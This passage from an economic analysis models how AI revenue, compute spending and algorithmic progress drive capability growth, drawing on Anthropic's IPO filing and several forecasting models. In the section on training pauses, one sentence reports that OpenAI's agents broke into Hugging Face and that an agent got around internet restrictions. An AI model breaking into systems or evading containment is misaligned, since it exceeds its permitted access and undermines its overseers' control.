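| 109% a year (spending grows 40%) | 13 months | 9 months |
| 60% a year (spending stays flat) | 20 months | 11 months |
| 37% a year (spending halves) | 30 months | 12 months |
| None | No lasting growth | 15 months |

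Both views fit the past equally well because compute and algorithms improved together, but their forecasts are very different once spending slows. With spending halved, time horizon grows about 17-fold over four years if algorithms improve independently of compute, but only threefold if they depend on it.

Estimates of past algorithmic progress aren't enough to determine how less money would affect capability growth. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites figures from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares models that used similar amounts of training compute and finds that later ones scored higher, though the yearly gain varied sixteenfold. Such comparisons hold training compute fixed, but the compute developers used for experiments was growing over the same period and may have produced the improvement.

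*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates the compute used for experiments in the papers that introduced them. About half needed no more than eight H100 chips, or no more calculation than training GPT-2, a small model from 2019. The inventors of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, used one machine with eight older chips. Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and adds that researchers with less compute would use it more carefully.

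His count leaves out failed experiments and much of the later testing of whether ideas work in large models. If one idea in 50 succeeds, a developer has to pay for the other 49 too. Among innovations that needed a significant amount of computation, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year. On that trend, the typical innovation in 2028 would use around 1,000 H100s. That is a small fraction of the equivalent of 1.7 million that OpenAI had at the end of 2025, so a budget cut would limit how many ideas it could test more than the size of a typical test.

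An invention that costs little to develop can still need a lot of compute to deliver its full benefit. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small Transformers and small LSTMs, the older design that Transformers replaced. The LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformers to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. So the Transformer's advantage grew with scale, while most of the other changes they tested helped small and large models about equally.

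Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of the efficiency gains they can reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the Transformer and a better balance between model size and training data. They find that both changes help more as compute grows. If they are right, part of what looks like algorithmic progress would have stopped without growing compute. However, the 88% figure is a long extrapolation to 2023 compute levels, because their largest model had only 29 million parameters.

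The evidence suggests that researchers can invent many improvements with little compute, but need more to test them at scale and get their full benefit. With flat spending, the doubling time would therefore be between the 11 and 20 months in the table.

### Costlier gains and a possible ceiling

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio and colleagues, warns that a sharp cut in investment would create "a potential ceiling on capability progress". "Ceiling" is a strong word here, because the report expects better algorithms to provide more of the gains once training compute grows more slowly.

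The report also includes four scenarios for 2030 from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The OECD considers all four plausible. In one, progress stalls, and a large drop in investment is one possible cause. In another, progress slows partly because investors see lower returns. The OECD compares this slowdown to the discovery of antibiotics, which slowed after researchers had found the easy ones. In the other two scenarios, progress continues or accelerates.

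The philosopher Toby Ord argues that gains from scaling are becoming more expensive even without a loss of funding. Part of his argument concerns reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a reward for success. Suppose a developer uses 100 units of compute for pretraining and 10 for reinforcement learning. Ten times as much reinforcement learning raises the total from 110 to 200, which is less than double. The next tenfold increase raises it from 200 to 1,100. Developers have been making increases of the first kind, and Ord expects appreciable slowing from 2027.

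He also found that letting models work longer on each answer brings sharply diminishing returns on METR's time horizon, according to *Two AI Metrics Diverged*. Scores on a benchmark that ignores cost can keep rising while each gain becomes more expensive. Reinforcement learning also works best where a computer can check the answer, so coding scores may overstate progress in other areas.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, made the same case in an older report on early coding models. Increasing the training budget from $10 million to $100 million raised the share of programs that worked from about 65% to 75%, and a $1 trillion budget would have raised it to only about 90%. But users had already exceeded those predictions by finding better ways to use existing models.

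Falling costs can offset much of what Ord describes. With γ at 0.45, doubling the time horizon takes about 4.6 times as much training compute if algorithms stay the same. If chips improve by 49% a year and algorithms improve 3.5-fold, the same budget buys 5.2 times as much effective compute as the year before, enough to double the time horizon every 11 months. Ord's argument therefore matters most if algorithmic progress slows along with spending.

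### Cheap compute after a bust

A bust could help the developers that survive it. Suppose five developers each rent 20 units of compute, two go bankrupt, and rents fall by half. The other three could then rent all 100 units, giving each about 33, or two-thirds more than before, for less money. The most capable model might improve faster for a while, even though the total amount of compute had not grown.

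Developers with few existing chip rental contracts would gain most from lower prices. Anthropic has promised to pay about $70 billion in one year, mostly at prices it has already agreed, so a rival that rented at the new, lower prices could undercut it. The advantage would fade as the chips aged, unless someone kept buying new ones.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* shows that a developer with a fixed budget keeps improving its models as long as hardware and shared algorithms improve. On tests with a maximum score, its models eventually catch up with those of richer rivals. On open-ended measures such as time horizon, the richer developer can stay ahead, so the frontier still depends on how much the largest companies spend.

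### The training pauses of 2026

Developers also delayed training in 2026 for reasons unrelated to revenue. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it had put off training a powerful model because of security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). The company had plenty of cash when Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks for its next top model.

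OpenAI stopped some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, as Axios reported in August. In September it paused training of its most capable models after an agent got around internet restrictions, according to the Press Trust of India.

If the Epoch Capabilities Index rises 14 points a year, a six-week delay would leave it about 1.6 points lower than it would otherwise be. A safety pause delays the next model immediately and leaves the chips available for customers, whereas a shortage of money would affect models only after the lead time. A shortfall of that size in late 2026 or early 2027 would therefore not be evidence that weak revenue had slowed AI.

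The two causes could become harder to separate later. A developer that releases its next model late may lose sales, and investors may then treat the lower revenue as a sign of weak demand.

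## Models of the whole loop

When weak revenue leads to less compute, the next models improve less and earn less than they otherwise would have, so the shortfall can grow with each cycle. Gains from strong revenue can compound in the same way. The strength of this feedback depends on who pays for compute and how far ahead they look, and researchers make very different assumptions about both.

### A simple version of the loop

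The model below is an illustration with invented numbers, not a forecast. It makes three assumptions:

1. Revenue rises as effective compute to the power b. If b is 0.5, four times as much effective compute doubles revenue.
2. The developer spends a fixed share of its revenue on compute.
3. Hardware and algorithms improve at a steady rate g, so each dollar buys more effective compute every year.

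The growth rates are logarithmic, which means they add up when the quantities multiply. If spending grows at rate x, effective compute grows at x + g, and revenue grows at b times that. Spending is a fixed share of revenue, so it must grow at the same rate as revenue:

x = b(x + g)

Solving for x gives the growth of spending:

x = bg ÷ (1 − b)

Suppose hardware and algorithms together improve fourfold a year, which is about what 30% better hardware and threefold better algorithms would give.

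| b | Revenue when effective compute rises tenfold | Yearly growth of spending | Yearly growth of effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No change | None | 4-fold |
| 0.3 | 2-fold | 1.8-fold | 7.2-fold |
| 0.5 | 3.2-fold | 4-fold | 16-fold |
| 0.8 | 6.3-fold | 256-fold | 1,024-fold |

The first row describes the developer with a fixed budget in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, whose models keep improving because hardware and algorithms do.

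Growth rises so steeply with b because the effect of extra compute compounds. An extra 1% of effective compute brings in b% more revenue, which buys b% more compute, which brings in b²% more revenue, and so on. When b is below 1, the increases in compute, including the first 1%, add up to 1 ÷ (1 − b)%. When b reaches 1, each increase is as large as the one before and the total has no limit.

### Delays, shortfalls and outside money

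A real developer has to wait for its compute. If each year's revenue pays for the next year's compute, the growth of spending becomes

growth this year = b × (growth last year + g)

The table shows what happens after a year in which spending was flat.

| Growth of spending | b = 0.3 | b = 0.5 | b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 1.5-fold | 2-fold | 4-fold |
| Second year | 1.7-fold | 2.8-fold | 16-fold |
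| Third year | 1.8-fold | 3.4-fold | 64-fold |
| Eventually | 1.8-fold | 4-fold | No limit |

When b is below 1, the delay doesn't change the eventual growth rate, but spending takes longer to reach it. When b is 1, spending still accelerates without limit, though no longer all at once.

Suppose that b is 0.5 and customers permanently pay 30% less for any given level of capability. Spending falls 30% below its old path in the next year, 41% below in the year after, and eventually 51% below, after which it grows at its old rate. Effective compute ends up about three months behind its old path. This delay is the same for any b below 1, because a higher b makes the shortfall larger but also makes effective compute grow faster.

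If customers come to care less about further improvements and b drops from 0.5 to 0.3, spending grows 1.8-fold a year instead of fourfold for as long as b stays at 0.3. A bad year for revenue is therefore much less serious than the saturation of demand that Understanding AI describes as possible.

Outside money changes the growth rate only if it changes relative to revenue. If investors always add one dollar for each dollar of revenue, the developer can afford more compute, but its spending grows no faster. A fixed sum soon matters little as revenue grows. But if the ratio of total spending to revenue rises by 20% a year, and b is 0.5, spending grows 5.8-fold a year instead of fourfold. If the ratio falls by 20% a year, spending grows only 2.6-fold. These effects are larger than 20% because a change in spending also changes later revenue, which changes spending again.

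Anthropic's accounts show that it is unrealistic to assume compute spending is a fixed share of revenue. Hindustan Times puts the company's revenue at $376 million in the first quarter of 2025. By the second quarter of 2026, revenue had risen about 31-fold and compute spending about sixfold. Compute's share of revenue then went back up, from 48% to 58% in the third quarter. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026) reports that the adjusted operating margin fell from about 19% to 15% over the same period.

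The share may rise further. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest compute deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers have delivered everything. That is about one and a half times Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. The company is also starting to buy its own chips and install them in rented data centres, which takes more cash upfront than renting them.

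Another weakness of the simple model is that it treats g as fixed. If algorithms improve only as fast as developers can run experiments, as Whitfill and colleagues assume, a cut in spending lowers g too.

### Three loops that add up

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham and colleagues let spending affect algorithms. They describe each link by its elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Multiplying the elasticities around a loop gives the loop's strength. They consider three kinds of loop:

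1. Better AI helps to improve algorithms, and better algorithms make better AI. This is the core loop.
2. Better AI brings in money for training compute and data, which make better AI.
3. Better AI brings in money for experiments and for running AI researchers, which improve algorithms.

AI progress keeps accelerating by itself if the three strengths add up to more than 1:

ε(Ȧ,C) × ε(C,A) ÷ (1 − ε(Ȧ,A))
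+ ε(Y,C) × [ε(C,T) + ε(C,D)]
+ ε(C,A) × ε(Y,C) × [ε(Ȧ,E) + ε(Ȧ,K)] ÷ (1 − ε(Ȧ,A)) > 1

C is capability, A is the efficiency of algorithms, Ȧ is the rate at which A improves, and Y is economic output or a developer's budget. T is training compute, D is data, E is compute for experiments, and K is compute for running AI researchers. ε(Y,C) is the percentage rise in Y from a 1% rise in C. Dividing by 1 − ε(Ȧ,A) allows for new ideas becoming harder to find as algorithms improve.

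In the simple model, b is the strength of the second loop without data, ε(Y,C) × ε(C,T). Under the full condition, progress can accelerate even when b is well below 1, because the strengths of the loops add together. If the core loop had a strength of 0.5 and the other two had 0.3 each, none could sustain an acceleration alone, but their total would be 1.1, enough to sustain one.

Cunningham and colleagues have not estimated that total, because their calculation covers only the core loop. They leave the economic loops to later work because modeling them would require five more elasticities and they probably act more slowly. They find that the core loop would sustain an acceleration if each extra ECI point made AI research at least 15% more productive. Algorithms have historically improved about as fast as research effort has grown, and capability, measured on an exponential version of the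 ECI, rises by about 6.5% for each 1% increase in effective compute. The threshold is therefore 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15.

Cunningham and colleagues compare this with a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them about four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released together with Claude Code in February 2025, so the reported gain is 9% per point, compounded. They think the engineers probably overestimated the benefit, but also that the gain per point has been rising.

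At 9% per point, the core loop has a strength of about 0.6 (0.09 × 6.5), so the economic loops would have to supply the other 0.4. If Y means GDP, they probably supply very little so far. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that the paper cites, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years.

If Y means a developer's budget, the economic loops could be much stronger, because better models help a company raise money as well as sell more. Cunningham and colleagues write that AI companies' budgets depend more on investors' expectations than on current revenue. They ask for data on how the cost of raising money changes as models improve, but nobody has published any.

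Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026, six weeks after the date on their paper. The accounts weaken their point as it applies to Anthropic's current compute, because customers paid enough to cover nearly all of its cost in the first nine months of 2026. Expectations still support the compute Anthropic has ordered for later years. Observer reports that $70.7 billion is due in the year to September 2027, more than twice Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

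Investors were willing to back those orders. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised more than $107 billion in November. That total includes a separate $26 billion sale of shares to business partners, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Broadcom, so companies that sell chips and compute again helped their customer pay for them. OpenAI is a better example of the original point because it spent far more than it earned in 2025.

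### A rough estimate of b

The 6.5 in this calculation also makes it possible to estimate b. It means a tenfold increase in effective compute adds about 15 points to the ECI. Since the end of 2024, OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue has risen tenfold for every 17-point rise in the ECI. If better models caused all of that growth, b would be 15 ÷ 17, or about 0.9.

A b that high is hard to believe, because spending in the simple model would then grow more than 10,000-fold a year. The pace of the ECI suggests a much lower b. With fourfold yearly improvement in hardware and algorithms, the ECI in the simple model rises 9 points a year when spending is flat, 13 points when b is 0.3, and 18 points when b is 0.5. The actual trend of 14 points a year fits a b of about 0.36.

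Much of the growth in revenue since 2024 must then have had other causes, such as companies learning to use agents. Some of the newest revenue also came too recently to have been spent on compute. The 0.36 estimate is also uncertain, because outside money paid for much of the compute behind recent models, and because the 6.5 comes from comparing models released at different times, so it may include gains that came from better algorithms.

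Even the lower figure of 0.36, added to the core loop's 0.6, brings the total almost to the threshold of 1, before counting data or the third loop. However, the condition assumes that investment rises in proportion to output, and Anthropic's compute spending grew far more slowly than its revenue. The inputs are too uncertain to show whether the total is above or below 1. The ECI has climbed steadily so far, without accelerating, but most of the compute that developers ordered with 2026 revenue has not arrived yet.

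### GATE and the investor who knows the future

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, covers the whole economy. It links investment to output in four steps:

1. Money buys chips, chip factories and data centres, and pays for research into better hardware and software. The result is a growing stock of effective compute.
2. More compute for training lets AI do a larger share of the tasks that people do today. More compute for running models provides more "digital workers" to do them.
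3. Digital workers, people and other capital together produce the economy's output.
4. People consume part of the output, and the rest pays for further investment, including investment in AI.

This loop slows down because building capacity quickly costs more than building it gradually, hardware efficiency has physical limits, and energy can run short. Tasks that AI cannot yet do also hold back the whole economy. If AI does half of all tasks a thousand times faster but the economy needs both halves, the half that people still do limits output.

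In *GATE*, one imaginary planner decides how much to invest, in place of separate investors, lenders and AI companies. The planner aims to maximize the value of people's consumption over time and, in the basic version, knows the future perfectly. Suppose that $1 trillion of AI investment brings in nothing for ten years and then pays $3 trillion. At an interest rate of 10%, that payment is worth $1.16 trillion today, so the planner invests despite the decade without revenue.

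Uncertainty makes the same project much less attractive. If there is an even chance that it will pay only $1 trillion, the average payment is $2 trillion, which is worth $0.77 trillion today, so the planner doesn't invest. *GATE* can optionally include this kind of uncertainty. The planner then doesn't know how much compute it takes to automate work and updates its beliefs as results come in, which generally leads to more moderate investment. Another option makes the planner ignore some of the benefits that research brings to others, as a private company might, which also lowers investment.

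The amount the planner recommends depends on settings the user chooses, such as how much compute full automation would take and how costly it is to expand quickly. Whatever the settings, it is the amount that would be best for consumers in the long run. A developer's shareholders could be right to invest less, because the company collects only part of the benefit and may go bankrupt before that benefit arrives.

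The paper accepts that economists could challenge several of its assumptions. In the model, the list of tasks is fixed, so AI never creates new kinds of work. People who lose their tasks either move smoothly to the remaining ones or leave the labour force for good. The model also leaves out data and treats algorithmic progress as a single number that applies equally at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues found that the most important improvements help large models more, which counts against this last assumption.

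The assumption of perfect foresight matters most for the link between revenue and compute. In the basic version, the planner has none of the doubts about timing that made Amodei limit Anthropic's orders, so the model cannot show how fear of a shortfall affects spending.

### Revenue as a measure of capability

The AI Futures Project uses revenue in a different way, as a sign of how capable AI has become. Its rule of thumb, a tenfold rise in revenue per 15 ECI points, turns a revenue forecast into a capability forecast:

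future ECI = ECI today + 15 × log₁₀(future revenue ÷ revenue today)

OpenAI and Anthropic had combined annualized revenue of about $130 billion in the autumn of 2026, when the frontier score was 167. By this rule, the score would be about 182 when that revenue reached $1.3 trillion.

The date depends on how fast revenue grows, and the project assumes that growth will slow. If revenue triples in the first year, doubles in the second and grows by two-thirds in the third, it would reach $1.3 trillion in the autumn of 2029. If it kept rising tenfold every 15 months, it would reach that level around the beginning of 2028, and the ECI's own trend would reach 182 at about the same time. Slower revenue growth alone therefore pushes the forecast date back by well over a year.

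That is reasonable if revenue slows because models are improving less. It can be misleading if revenue slows for other reasons, such as a price war or a shortage of compute for customers, which would lower revenue without making any model worse. The rule also leaves out how developers pay for the next model. A revenue shortfall changes the forecast at once, but it would take a year or more to change the amount of compute.

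### The same shortfall in each model

A permanent 30% loss of revenue has a different meaning in each model.

| Model | What the loss changes | Effect on capability |
|---|---|---|
| Simple loop | The budget for compute | About three months' delay, then the same growth as before |
| Cunningham and colleagues | The money in the second and third loops | None on the core loop itself. The others weaken if improvements also bring in less extra money |
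| *GATE*, basic version | Nothing unexpected, because the planner already knew | None beyond what the plan allowed for |
| *GATE* with uncertainty | The planner's beliefs, if AI also automates less than expected | Less investment and slower automation |
| AI Futures Project | The estimate of how capable AI is | About 2.3 ECI points, or two months of progress |

The delays of two and three months are similar only by chance. The AI Futures figure reflects a revised estimate of capability, while the simple loop describes a change in capability itself. Neither includes an investor panic, which would make the delay longer.

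In both the simple loop and Cunningham and colleagues' model, losing some revenue at every level of capability sets growth back only temporarily, but growth stays slower if each improvement raises revenue by a smaller percentage. This difference matters more than the size of the delay, so forecasters should pay more attention to how much revenue rises when a clearly better model comes out than to whether revenue missed a target in one quarter.

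### Using AI to build AI

Developers could also improve their models by using AI in their own research, and this core loop doesn't require customers. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish between the narrow skills that help to improve algorithms and the broader skills that customers pay for. The narrow skills could improve faster and faster while revenue and the rest of the economy barely changed.

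Developers are already moving in this direction. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months, so it started at no more than 1%. Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of human researchers. The model's choice was better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025.

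This route doesn't need customers, but it still needs compute to run the AI systems that do the research, run their experiments, and train the next model. Suppose half of a research project's time is spent thinking and writing code, and half waiting for experiments. AI that does the first half ten times faster makes the whole project only 1.8 times faster. If the developer also loses half of its compute and experiments take twice as long, the project takes slightly longer than it did without AI.

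AI may also run out of easy improvements. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of the low-level programs that run calculations on a chip. If these already use 50% of the chip's computing power, they can become at most twice as efficient. Progress may come in spurts, where AI quickly improves one part of the process but is then held up by another part that it can't yet speed up.

Their estimate of the core loop's strength is 0.6, which implies that AI research would not keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. Each improvement makes the next one easier, but not by enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, so growth slows. Using AI in research would let a developer make more progress per dollar of compute, but it would still need more money to keep its earlier pace. That could change if the gain per ECI point rises from 9% to 15%.

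Anthropic presents automated AI research as a way to win customers, not as a way to do without them. Its plan to have AI take over AI research, which thezvi sums up as "closing the loop", is meant to keep it from losing to rivals. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reports a draft passage in which Anthropic says that new models drive use and revenue and that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to stay competitive. AI that speeds up research would let Anthropic release models more often, and the revenue from those models would pay for more compute.

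If revenue fell short of expectations, Anthropic could draw on more than $230 billion from its September cash balance, the share sale and the sale to business partners. That would cover training, research and internal use for almost two decades at the rate of the first half of 2026, about $12 billion a year. But Anthropic has promised to pay for far more compute than that. If customers paid nothing, the same money would cover those payments for less than two and a half years, not counting wages, unless Anthropic could get out of some of its contracts.
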